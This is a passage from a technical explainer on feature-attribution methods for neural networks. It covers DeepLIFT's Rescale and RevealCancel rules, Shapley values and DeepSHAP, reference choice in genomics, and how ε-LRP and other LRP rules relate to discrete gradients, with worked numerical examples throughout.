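The first step swaps the order of summation, and the other two use the assumption. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends the result to a network of any depth.

The proof requires the total at each layer to be right, but the layer can divide that total among its inputs in any way. It also doesn't show that the chain rule is the only way to combine layers. The chain rule for multipliers is a definition, which Shrikumar and colleagues describe as consistent with summation-to-delta, whereas the chain rule for derivatives is a theorem about the function. Their 2016 version derived the multiplier rule from an assumption called linear composition, under which a unit that caused a certain fraction of the change in a later unit is assigned the same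 fraction of that later unit's contribution to the output.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

What remains is to choose the multipliers for a single step. The **Linear rule** covers weighted sums. If $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then the bias $b$ is the same in both forward passes and cancels:

$$\Delta z = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad C_{x_i \to z} = w_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad m_{x_i \to z} = w_i .$$

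The **Rescale rule** covers activation functions with one input, such as ReLU. The single input must receive the whole change, so for $y = g(z)$

$$m_{z \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z},$$

which is the slope of the straight line between two points on the graph of $g$. When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, the division becomes unstable, and programs use the ordinary derivative instead.

In the example, the multiplier is $3/3 = 1$ for the first ReLU and $3/6 = \tfrac12$ for the second. Going back from $y$,

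$$m_{x_1 \to y} = 3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 + (-1) \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 5, \qquad m_{x_2 \to y} = 3 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) + (-1) \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = -4 .$$

Multiplying by the changes of 2 and 1 gives contributions of 10 and −4, which add up to 6. Gradient × input gave 8 and −5, which add up to only 3 because it left out the 3 that came from the second unit's bias.

DeepLIFT assigns nothing to that bias, but the bias still affects the features' contributions because it helps determine how much of the change in $z_2$ passes through the ReLU, and therefore the multiplier. With a bias of 0 instead of −3, the second ReLU would have been on all the way from the reference to the input, its multiplier would have been 1, and the contributions would have been 8 and −5.

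A single ReLU with a bias of −10, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, shows the practical difference more sharply. With a reference of 0:

| $x$ | $y$ | Gradient × input: to $x$ | Gradient × input: to the bias | DeepLIFT: to $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −10 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | −10 | 2 |

Between the first two rows the output rises by 0.1, while the gradient × input score for $x$ rises by 10.1. At $x = 10.1$ the DeepLIFT multiplier is $0.1/10.1$, so the contribution equals the output.

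DeepLIFT also assigns contributions when a unit that was active at the reference switches off. Shrikumar and colleagues give a network with two inputs whose references are both 0, in which one ReLU has the value 2 at the reference. When both inputs are −1, that ReLU is off and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients for both inputs are zero, but DeepLIFT attributes one third of the 0.4 decrease to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$.

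### RevealCancel and the minimum of two inputs

The Rescale rule treats everything that enters a ReLU as one sum, and this can hide inputs that cancel each other. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

At $(3, 1)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, the output is 1. The weighted sum $i_1 - i_2$ and the ReLU's output both change by 2, so the multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 3 directly and $-3$ through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The second input contributes 1. Rescale therefore gives $(0, 1)$, although raising the second input from 0 to 1 would not have changed the output if the first had stayed at 0. Gradient × input and integrated gradients give the same attributions.

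The **RevealCancel rule** separates the positive terms from the negative ones before the activation function. For a weighted sum $z$, let $\Delta z^+$ be the sum of the positive terms $w_i \Delta x_i$ and $\Delta z^-$ the sum of the negative terms. With $z^0$ for the reference value of $z$, the rule sets

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[g(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - g(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[g(z^0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - g(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big],$$

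$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[g(z^0 + \Delta z^-) - g(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[g(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - g(z^0 + \Delta z^+)\big].$$

Each line averages the effects of adding one group of terms before and after the other. The two groups then have separate multipliers, $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$.

For the minimum, $\Delta z^+ = 3$ and $\Delta z^- = -1$. The positive group raises the ReLU output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so averaging gives $\Delta y^+ = 2.5$. The negative group changes nothing if it comes first and lowers the ReLU output by 1 if it comes second, so $\Delta y^- = -0.5$. Because the network's output subtracts the ReLU output, the first input gets $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and the second gets $-(-0.5) = 0.5$.

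This example also qualifies the claim that DeepLIFT avoids sudden jumps. Under Rescale, the input $(1.01, 1)$ has contributions $(0, 1)$, while $(0.99, 1)$ has $(0.99, 0)$. All the credit moves from the second input to the first, although the output changes only from 1 to 0.99. The change at the ReLU is continuous, as Shrikumar and colleagues say, but the ReLU's reference value lies exactly at its corner, so its multiplier is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. In a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero reference, every unit has its reference value at the corner, and Rescale reduces to gradient × input. RevealCancel gives the two inputs nearly equal shares at both $(1.01, 1)$ and $(0.99, 1)$.

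Keeping the two groups apart through a whole network requires a special case for hidden units whose positive and negative parts cancel exactly. For such a unit, $\Delta x_i = 0$, so the sign of $w_i \Delta x_i$ can't determine which group it belongs to. The Linear rule therefore sends half the weight to each group, so that neither part disappears from the backward pass.

RevealCancel isn't always preferable to Rescale. Suppose a ReLU with a bias of −10 receives positive terms of 12 and negative terms of −11, with a reference of zero. The terms sum to 1, which is below the threshold of 10, so the unit is off for both the input and the reference, and Rescale assigns nothing to any of its inputs. RevealCancel assigns 1 to the positive group and −1 to the negative group, because the positive terms alone would have switched the unit on. If sums below the threshold are noise, RevealCancel passes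 that noise back to the inputs.

### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

Averaging over the two possible orders is an idea from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of a player is the average amount that the player adds to a team, over all orders in which the players can join. For attribution, the players are the $n$ features, and a feature joins by changing from its reference value to its actual one:

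$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big],$$

where $x_S$ takes its actual values for the features in $S$ and its reference values elsewhere. For the minimum at $(3, 1)$, whichever input joins second adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) first linked DeepLIFT to Shapley values, and this connection led to the RevealCancel rule. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then gave a reason to prefer Shapley values. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy completeness, missingness (unchanged features get no attribution), and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least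 as much as before in every combination with the others, its attribution must not fall. DeepLIFT satisfies completeness and missingness but not always consistency.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for all $2^n$ subsets of features, which is infeasible for an image. DeepLIFT approximates them in a fixed number of passes, regardless of the number of features. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, identify the source of the approximation. Rescale gives the exact Shapley value for the activation function, which has only one player, and passes it back through the weighted sum as if the two steps were unrelated. RevealCancel treats the sum and the activation function together, but with only two players, the positive and negative groups.

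Two players are exact for the minimum. With three inputs they no longer suffice, as one can check for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$ at $(2, 1, -2)$ with reference zero, where the output is 1:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| RevealCancel | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 1.33 | 0.83 | −1.17 |

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review, calls DeepLIFT's estimates biased, meaning their error is systematic. It describes a slower alternative, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, that had less bias in an empirical study but needs at least one model evaluation per feature. A Shapley value with a fixed reference depends only on outputs of $f$, so functionally equivalent networks always have the same Shapley values. DeepLIFT makes its approximations inside the layers, so two such networks can have different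 errors, which is relevant to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's objection.

Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of DeepLIFT, computes each component's multipliers from its Shapley values. The two methods differed most on the maximum function, where the original DeepLIFT rule gives all the credit to the largest input. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to share out credit among three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won 5 dollars, a prize equal to the highest score. DeepLIFT's rule assigns $(5, 0, 0)$, whereas the Shapley values are $(3, 2, 0)$. People's answers were much closer to the Shapley values. This is evidence about how people share out credit in a simple game, but weaker evidence about what an explanation of a large network should report.

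DeepSHAP now usually means averaging DeepLIFT over many references, but the 2017 paper did something else. It used a single reference, the average input. That gives the intended values if the features are independent and the network is linear. Chen and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2017 paper, call this a problem in the original method and replace it with an average of attributions. For a set $D$ of references,

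$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} \phi_i(x, x').$$

The two procedures can give different results even for a single ReLU. Suppose the input is 1 and the references are −2 and 2. The average reference is 0, and the input's contribution relative to it is 1. The contributions relative to −2 and 2 are 1 and −1, which average to 0. If the question is how far the output lies above its average over the references, 0 is the correct answer, because the output and that average are both 1.

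Chen and colleagues prove that averaging the exact Shapley values for each reference gives the Shapley values for a distribution of references, if missing features are filled in from the references while ignoring correlations between features. When DeepLIFT is used to approximate the values for each reference, its approximation error remains in the average.

Layer-by-layer propagation can explain a chain of models whose owners won't share them with each other, which a method based on $f$ alone cannot do. For example, a bank's loan model may take a credit score as input, and the company that computes the score may refuse to share its model. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) let each institution explain its own model and pass attributions back to the previous institution in the chain. The credit score is a real quantity that one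 institution produces and another uses, so an explanation that passes through it reflects how the models are actually connected.

### Choosing the reference and the target

DeepLIFT computes each input feature's contribution as a multiplier times the feature's difference from its reference value, so a feature that equals its reference value gets zero. With a black reference image, black pixels therefore always get zero attribution. Chen and colleagues observed this effect in a classifier with 75.56% accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. A black reference left dark regions with almost no attribution, even where the researchers judged them important by eye. Using 1,000 randomly chosen training images as references instead gave dark pixels a substantial share. Integrated gradients showed the same bias.

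Choosing a reference also means choosing which question to ask about a prediction. Chen and colleagues used health records to predict death within fifteen years, and explained their model's prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex mattered most when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, as a doctor would probably want, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

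Networks that read DNA usually encode each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Because the four numbers always add up to 1, subtracting a constant from all four first-layer weights and adding it to the bias doesn't change the output for any real sequence. But DeepLIFT uses these weights as its multipliers, so with an all-zero reference the subtraction changes the contributions. Suppose the weights for A, C, G and T are 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the letter is A. The position contributes 5 to the unit before the mean weight of 4 is subtracted, and 1 afterward. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend this subtraction because otherwise some positions get systematically inflated scores.

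The inconsistency comes from using four zeros as the reference, which doesn't represent any letter. The two versions of the network give different outputs for that input, so they are not functionally equivalent. If the reference is 0.25 for every letter, the position contributes 1 both before and after the subtraction, because the changes from the reference at a position add up to zero.

The user must also decide which unit to explain. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, which limits the total contribution that the features can share. Take $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ with both references at 0, where the sigmoid equals 0.5. At $(100, 0)$ the output is almost exactly 1, and the first feature contributes 0.5. At $(100, 100)$ the output is nearly the same, but each feature contributes 0.25. The first feature's score halves because the second feature also supports the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues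 therefore explain the sum before the sigmoid, where the first feature contributes 100 in both cases.

For a softmax they do the same and then subtract each feature's mean contribution across the classes. If a feature contributes 5, 2 and 2 to the scores of three classes, the adjusted contributions are 2, −1 and −1. A feature that raises every class score equally gets zero, as it should, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

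### The digit and DNA experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network with 99.2% test accuracy. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They scored each pixel for both classes, subtracted the target-class score from the original-class score, and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They measured success by the change in the log-odds between the two classes and reported the distribution of these changes over 1,000 test images.

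DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds more than the other backpropagation methods did. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and using ten steps instead of five made little difference. The paper concludes from this that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on MNIST. DeepLIFT's advantage therefore seems to come from how RevealCancel handles inputs that cancel each other, rather than from using finite differences. Erasing a pixel sets it to zero, which was also the reference value for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, so the test measures effects relative to the baseline these methods use.

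In the second experiment, the researchers generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the short patterns, or motifs, to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. They therefore knew where the relevant features were. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned to predict separately whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained the GATA1 motif, and whether it contained the TAL1 motif.

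For each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the attribution on each match. A good method should assign attribution to TAL1 matches on the TAL1 task but not on the GATA1 task, and stronger matches should score higher. On the task that requires both motifs, each should score higher when the other is present.

- Guided backpropagation × input, which discards negative gradients at ReLUs, credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task and didn't show that the motifs worked together.
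- Gradient × input jumped at a match strength of about 7 and hardly distinguished the stronger matches from one another, which is the threshold problem in a trained network.
- Integrated gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less on the task that required both motifs.
- DeepLIFT with RevealCancel had no such misses.

Requiring both motifs resembles taking a minimum, so the last two results are what we would expect from the small example. But using RevealCancel in every layer also produced noise. As with LRP, the best results came from using different rules in different layers, with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer producing the cleanest maps. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that convolutional units act as motif detectors, and that the input to a detector that doesn't fire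 is mostly noise.

### DeepLIFT in genomics today

Genomics researchers still routinely use DeepLIFT in 2025 and 2026, mostly to find which letters of a DNA sequence drive a prediction. Their usual references are dinucleotide shuffles of the sequence. These random rearrangements keep the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters but break up the motifs. *ChromBPNet*, a model of how accessible DNA is to proteins, averages DeepLIFT scores over 20 shuffles of each sequence. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* also uses 20, and *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* uses 100 and then averages over six trained models.

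DeepLIFT scores are often an intermediate step. In *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, software picks out short stretches with high attribution and matches them against a database of known binding motifs. *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* uses a single reference, comparing each person's genetic variants with the mean over all samples. It uses DeepLIFT rather than SHAP because DeepLIFT needed much less memory.

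Shuffled references are justified on practical grounds. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, from the documentation of a toolkit for DNA models, shows that with one shuffled reference, some letters inside a real motif get zero attribution because the shuffle put the same letter there. Averaging over more shuffles reduces this problem, with diminishing returns. The tutorial also acknowledges, "I do not think we actually know what the best reference is".

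Summation-to-delta also serves as a test of the software. Programs replace the derivative with a Rescale multiplier for a list of registered nonlinear operations, and they treat any other operation as linear. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* gives an example using BPNet, a model that predicts a profile of 1,000 logits. A custom layer multiplies each logit by its softmax probability and adds up the products. Because this layer was not on the list, the sum of the attributions differed from the true change in output by between 0.66 and 1.40. Splitting the layer into a multiplication step and a summing step, and registering the first as nonlinear, reduced the error to about $10^{-7}$.

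However, the total can be correct even if some of the change is credited to the wrong logits, so the test cannot detect that error. The registered step divides the change in each product by the change in its own logit. But each softmax probability depends on all 1,000 logits, so part of the change credited to one logit may be due to others.

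## Discrete gradients: replacing the derivative with a slope over a finite step

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that LRP and DeepLIFT "in some sense try to compute 'discrete gradients'". Their only explanation of the phrase was that a large step carries a method past the flat parts of a function. Later in 2017, Ancona and colleagues found formulas that make the description exact for two rules, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. By then, numerical analysts had used the term "discrete gradient" for two decades, with a definition strict enough to check each rule against. Rescale fits the definition, ε-LRP fits it under conditions that many networks don't meet, and the other LRP rules don't fit it.

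### A chain rule with replaceable slopes

Ancona and colleagues take the path-by-path sum that gives a network's gradient, keep the paths and the weights, and allow any function $g(z)$ in place of the activation's derivative $f'(z)$. (In this section $f$ is an activation function when its argument is a weighted sum $z$, and the whole network when its argument is an input $x$.) They write the result as

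$$\frac{\partial^g y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \Big( \prod w_p \prod g(z)_p \Big),$$

where $p$ runs over the paths from $x_i$ to $y$. With $g = f'$ this is the ordinary partial derivative. Three attribution methods then differ only in the slope and in the number that multiplies the result. A bar marks a value on the reference input.

| Method | Slope at each activation | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
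| Gradient × input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| ε-LRP, with ε close to zero | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $\dfrac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

The DeepLIFT row follows directly from the Linear and Rescale rules and the chain rule for multipliers.

For ε-LRP the proof works backwards from the output. Suppose that every unit $k$ in some layer has relevance $R_k = x_k D_k$, where $D_k$ is the modified derivative of the output with respect to $x_k$. This holds at the output unit, whose relevance is its own value and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. For a unit $i$ one layer down, the rule gives

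$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{w_{ki}\,x_i}{z_k}\, x_k D_k = x_i \sum_k w_{ki}\, \frac{f(z_k)}{z_k}\, D_k = x_i D_i .$$

Every message to unit $i$ contains $x_i$, so $x_i$ factors out of the sum. The remaining sum is one step of backpropagation with $f(z)/z$ in place of $f'(z)$, so the same form holds in the lower layer and, by repeating the argument, at the input.

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, the same values as its derivative. At $z = 0$ the stabiliser turns $0/0$ into $0/\varepsilon = 0$, the value that most software uses for the derivative there. ε-LRP therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues credit two papers from 2016 with proving this earlier.

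People often quote the equality without its two conditions. One is that the stabiliser must be negligible, since otherwise the slope of an active ReLU is $z/(z + \varepsilon)$. With ε = 1, a unit whose weighted sum is 3 passes on three quarters of the gradient, and a unit whose sum is 0.1 passes on one eleventh. A large ε therefore suppresses weakly active units. These factors multiply along a path, so ten units in a row with sums of 3 leave 5.6% of the original slope.

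The bias must also stay in the denominator, counted once. (The ε-rule as Ancona and colleagues print it has the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input, but their proof uses the correct form.) If a program leaves the bias out, the slope becomes $f(z)/(z - b)$. In the first hidden layer this is closely related to DeepLIFT, because on an all-zero reference the weighted sum is just the bias and the Rescale slope is

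$$\frac{f(z) - f(b)}{z - b}.$$

With a negative bias, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) = 0$ and the two slopes agree, so both methods gave 10 and −4 in the two-input network of the earlier sections, whose only bias is −3. With a positive bias, the slopes can differ greatly. For the unit with contributions 1 and −0.9 and a bias of 3, the slope $f(z)/(z-b)$ is $3.1/0.1 = 31$, while the Rescale slope is $0.1/0.1 = 1$.

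Ancona and colleagues also show that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference if the network has no biases and its activation functions satisfy $f(0) = 0$. A zero input then makes every unit zero, so $\bar z$ and $f(\bar z)$ vanish from the Rescale slope, leaving $f(z)/z$. If the activations are also ReLUs, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same attributions. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales every weighted sum by that number, so no unit switches on or off along the line from zero to the input, and the average gradient along that line equals the gradient at the input.

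The formulation makes both methods easy to program. Ancona and colleagues print five lines of code for TensorFlow that register a replacement gradient for the activation functions. The replacement receives the gradient from the layer above and returns

$$\text{incoming gradient} \times \frac{\text{output}}{\text{input} + \varepsilon}.$$

An ordinary gradient call followed by multiplication with the input then produces ε-LRP, without any special layers. For Rescale, the replacement also needs each activation's input and output on the reference. The printed code adds ε whatever the sign of the input, whereas the rule adds it with the sign of $z$. Reusing the code with tanh would therefore give a very large slope to any unit whose weighted sum is close to −ε. The problem doesn't show up with ReLU, because its output is zero near −ε.

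### The definition from numerical analysis

Discrete gradients come from the simulation of physical systems. A mass on a spring with position $q$ and momentum $p$ has energy $\tfrac12(q^2 + p^2)$, which should stay constant. The simplest simulation method holds the rates of change fixed during each short time step. From $q = 1$ and $p = 0$, one step of length 0.1 leads to $(1, -0.1)$ and raises the energy from 0.5 to 0.505. Each further step also multiplies the energy by 1.01, so after a thousand steps it is about 21,000 times its initial value.

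The cure is to replace the gradient of the energy with a vector that accounts exactly for the change in energy over the whole step. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux (1998), in *Unified Approach to Hamiltonian Systems, Poisson Systems, Gradient Systems*, take their definition from a 1996 paper by Gonzalez. In the notation used here, a discrete gradient of a differentiable function $f$ is a continuous function $\overline{\nabla} f$ of two points such that

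$$\overline{\nabla} f(x', x) \cdot (x - x') = f(x) - f(x'), \qquad \overline{\nabla} f(x, x) = \nabla f(x).$$

A simulation of the spring then moves at right angles to the discrete gradient, so by the equation on the left its energy can't change, however long the step. The same equation is useful in optimisation. In *A geometric integration approach to smooth optimisation*, Ehrhardt, Riis and colleagues (2018) study a version of gradient descent that steps against a discrete gradient. It lowers its objective for every positive step size, whereas ordinary gradient descent does so only for small enough steps.

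Multiplying each component of a discrete gradient by the change in its feature gives that feature's attribution, and the equation on the left is then completeness. Unchanged features get zero attribution, so completeness implies Sensitivity(a), as it does for integrated gradients.

With one variable, the equation can be solved for the slope as long as the two points differ:

$$\overline{\nabla} f(x', x) = \frac{f(x) - f(x')}{x - x'}.$$

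With one variable, the only discrete gradient is the secant slope. With two or more, there is only one equation to satisfy, so adding any vector perpendicular to $x - x'$ to a solution gives another solution. McLachlan and colleagues say that discrete gradients are not unique, and Eidnes (2020) notes in *Order theory for discrete gradient methods* that there are in general infinitely many.

Most of the literature uses one of three constructions. The **mean value** discrete gradient is the average gradient on the straight line between the two points, the same average that integrated gradients uses. It meets the first condition because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, and the second because the average reduces to $\nabla f(x)$ when the points coincide.

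The **Itoh–Abe** discrete gradient changes the coordinates one at a time and takes a secant slope for each. With two variables, its components are

$$\frac{f(x_1, x'_2) - f(x'_1, x'_2)}{x_1 - x'_1}, \qquad \frac{f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, x'_2)}{x_2 - x'_2}.$$

It requires no derivatives, but it depends on the order of the coordinates. The **Gonzalez** discrete gradient starts from the gradient at the midpoint $m$ and adds a correction along the line between the points:

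$$\nabla f(m) + \frac{f(x) - f(x') - \nabla f(m)\cdot(x - x')}{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}\,(x - x').$$

The correction is zero for quadratic functions (*Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations*, 2025), so the discrete gradient for the spring is the gradient at the midpoint of the step.

These constructions disagree even on a small function. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, where the output rises by 1:

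| Discrete gradient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Itoh–Abe, changing $x_1$ first | 0 | 1 |
| Itoh–Abe, changing $x_2$ first | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gonzalez | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Mean value | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Both inputs change by 1, so the components are also the attributions. The averaged row contains the Shapley values, and averaging over all orders of the coordinates also gives the Shapley values when there are more features. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are thus both discrete gradients multiplied by the change in input, so knowing that a method uses a discrete gradient is not enough to tell how it divides credit.

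The Gonzalez discrete gradient suits attribution less well than some others because its correction depends on distances, and therefore on the units of the inputs. Measuring $x_1$ in units a tenth the size, so that it changes by 10 instead of 1, raises its attribution from 0.625 to about 0.748, while the attributions in the other rows stay the same. Eidnes proves that the mean value construction is the only discrete gradient that is always the gradient of some function of the second point. This property helps simulation methods, but it is not obviously a reason to prefer integrated gradients as an explanation.

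The definition of a discrete gradient assumes a differentiable function, but it applies unchanged to ReLU networks away from the borders between linear regions. At a border there is no gradient for the slopes to approach, which is why the Rescale attributions for the minimum of two inputs could jump when the reference was exactly at a ReLU's corner.

### Which propagation rules qualify

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule computes a discrete gradient. At a single activation function, its multiplier is the secant slope. Across the whole network, the contributions sum to the change in output, a property called summation-to-delta. As the input approaches the reference, each secant slope approaches a derivative, so by the chain rule the network's multipliers approach the gradient. A function of several features has many discrete gradients, and the arrangement of the layers determines which one Rescale computes.

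The slope assumes that every nonlinear operation has one input. Max-pooling has several and outputs the largest. Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient for it, as the public DeepLIFT code did at the time. Suppose two units have the values 0 and 2 on the reference and 3 and 1 on the input. The maximum rises by 1, from 2 to 3, but the ordinary gradient puts all the weight on the first unit and credits it with 3. The total is too high by 2 because the second unit held the maximum on the reference. Units that multiply two signals also need separate treatment.

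**RevealCancel** is nearly a discrete gradient. For a single unit with a smooth activation, its contributions add up to the right total, and both of its multipliers approach the derivative as the changes shrink. But McLachlan and colleagues' definition also requires continuity, and the slope RevealCancel assigns to an input can jump when the input's change switches sign. In the minimum example, the positive group had the multiplier $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$ and the negative group 0.5. A third input with weight 1 and a tiny change would have the slope 0.83 if the change were positive and 0.5 if it were negative. The jump has little effect on the attribution because the slope is multiplied by a change close to zero.

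**ε-LRP** depends on the activation function. Its slope can be written as

$$\frac{f(z)}{z} = \frac{f(z) - 0}{z - 0},$$

which is a secant slope from zero only if $f(0) = 0$. ReLU and tanh meet this condition. The sigmoid has the value 0.5 at zero, and softplus, the smooth function $\ln(1 + e^z)$, has the value 0.69. For the sigmoid the consequences are severe:

| $z$ | ε-LRP slope, $f(z)/z$ | Secant slope from 0 | Derivative |
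|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −49.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.246 | 0.121 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid's derivative is always positive and never exceeds 0.25, but near zero the slope used by ε-LRP is about 200 times too steep and has the wrong sign on one side of zero. Only the stabiliser limits how steep it gets. Ancona and colleagues therefore describe ε-LRP as gradient-based only for particular activation functions.

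Even with ReLU or tanh, ε-LRP's slopes don't form a discrete gradient of the network if it has biases. ε-LRP measures each unit's slope from a weighted sum of zero, but its final multiplication by $x_i$ measures the change from an input of zero. In the two-input network, the weighted sums are $2x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3$, and both are zero at the input $(0.5, 1)$, not at $(0, 0)$. With $(0.5, 1)$ as the reference, DeepLIFT finds the same slopes as ε-LRP at $(2, 1)$, namely 4 and −5. It multiplies them by the input changes, 1.5 and 0, and gets contributions of 6 and 0, which sum to the correct total of 6. ε-LRP multiplies the same slopes by 2 and 1, which gives a total of 3.

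Most networks lack even this reference. For example, no input gives units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ a weighted sum of zero at the same time. When a layer has more units than inputs and arbitrary biases, usually no input makes all its weighted sums zero, the point from which ε-LRP measures its slopes.

**The z⁺-, αβ- and γ-rules** fail for a different reason, which a purely linear unit is enough to show. For $y = 2x_1 - x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, the output is 3. Dividing each relevance by its input gives the slope that the rule implicitly assigns:

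| Rule | Relevances | Implied slopes |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −1 | 2, −1 |
| γ = 1 | 3.43, −0.43 | 1.71, −0.43 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 6, −3 | 3, −3 |
| z⁺ | 3, 0 | 1.5, 0 |

Every row conserves relevance and so satisfies the equation for the change in output with a reference of zero. But the gradient of this unit is $(2, -1)$ everywhere, and a discrete gradient must approach it as the step shrinks. Shrinking the input to $(0.02, 0.01)$ leaves the implied slopes in the table unchanged, because these rules depend only on the proportions of the contributions. The z⁺ slopes don't have a limit, because they vary with the direction of the input. Along $(1, 1)$ they are $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1.5, 0)$.

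These rules change the propagation at the weights, which no replacement slope at the activation functions can reproduce. Ancona and colleagues leave them out of their framework. Conservation alone therefore does not make a method a discrete gradient, and an argument about discrete gradients does not directly apply to most of the LRP rules in use.

### Whether LRP escapes saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the term "discrete gradients" to explain why LRP and DeepLIFT satisfy Sensitivity(a) and gradients do not. Their example of gradients failing, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ with a reference of 0, is a good test of the claim.

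| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $z = 1 - x$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

DeepLIFT's multiplier at the ReLU is $-1/-2 = \tfrac12$. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier for $x$ is $(-1)\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(-1) = \tfrac12$. The contribution of $x$ is therefore $2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the full increase in the output.

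LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator starts with a relevance of 1 at the output. The hidden unit contributes $-1 \cdot 0 = 0$ to the output and the bias contributes 1, so the bias gets all the relevance, and the hidden unit and $x$ get none. The relevance of $x$ has to be zero because LRP-0 equals gradient × input here and the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero.

Choosing a different LRP rule doesn't help. The ε-, γ-, αβ- and z⁺-rules all distribute relevance in proportion to contributions, and a ReLU that is off contributes nothing to the next layer. Leaving the bias out of the denominator produces $0/0$, which a stabiliser turns into zero, and the relevance of 1 disappears. Sharing each bias equally among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues did in their linear example, would give $x$ the correct 1, but it would also credit $x$ with 5 in the constant network $y = 5 + 0 \cdot x$. The correct answer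 in the saturation example is therefore no evidence that the method has detected the effect of $x$.

The 2017 claim holds for some saturating functions. For a single tanh unit without a bias, at $x = 3$, the output is 0.995 and the derivative is about 0.01. Gradient × input gives 0.03, while ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference both give 0.995. ε-LRP can therefore give a nonzero attribution on the flat part of an activation function that passes through the origin. But it propagates no relevance through a ReLU whose input is negative, and the example from Sundararajan and colleagues uses a ReLU.

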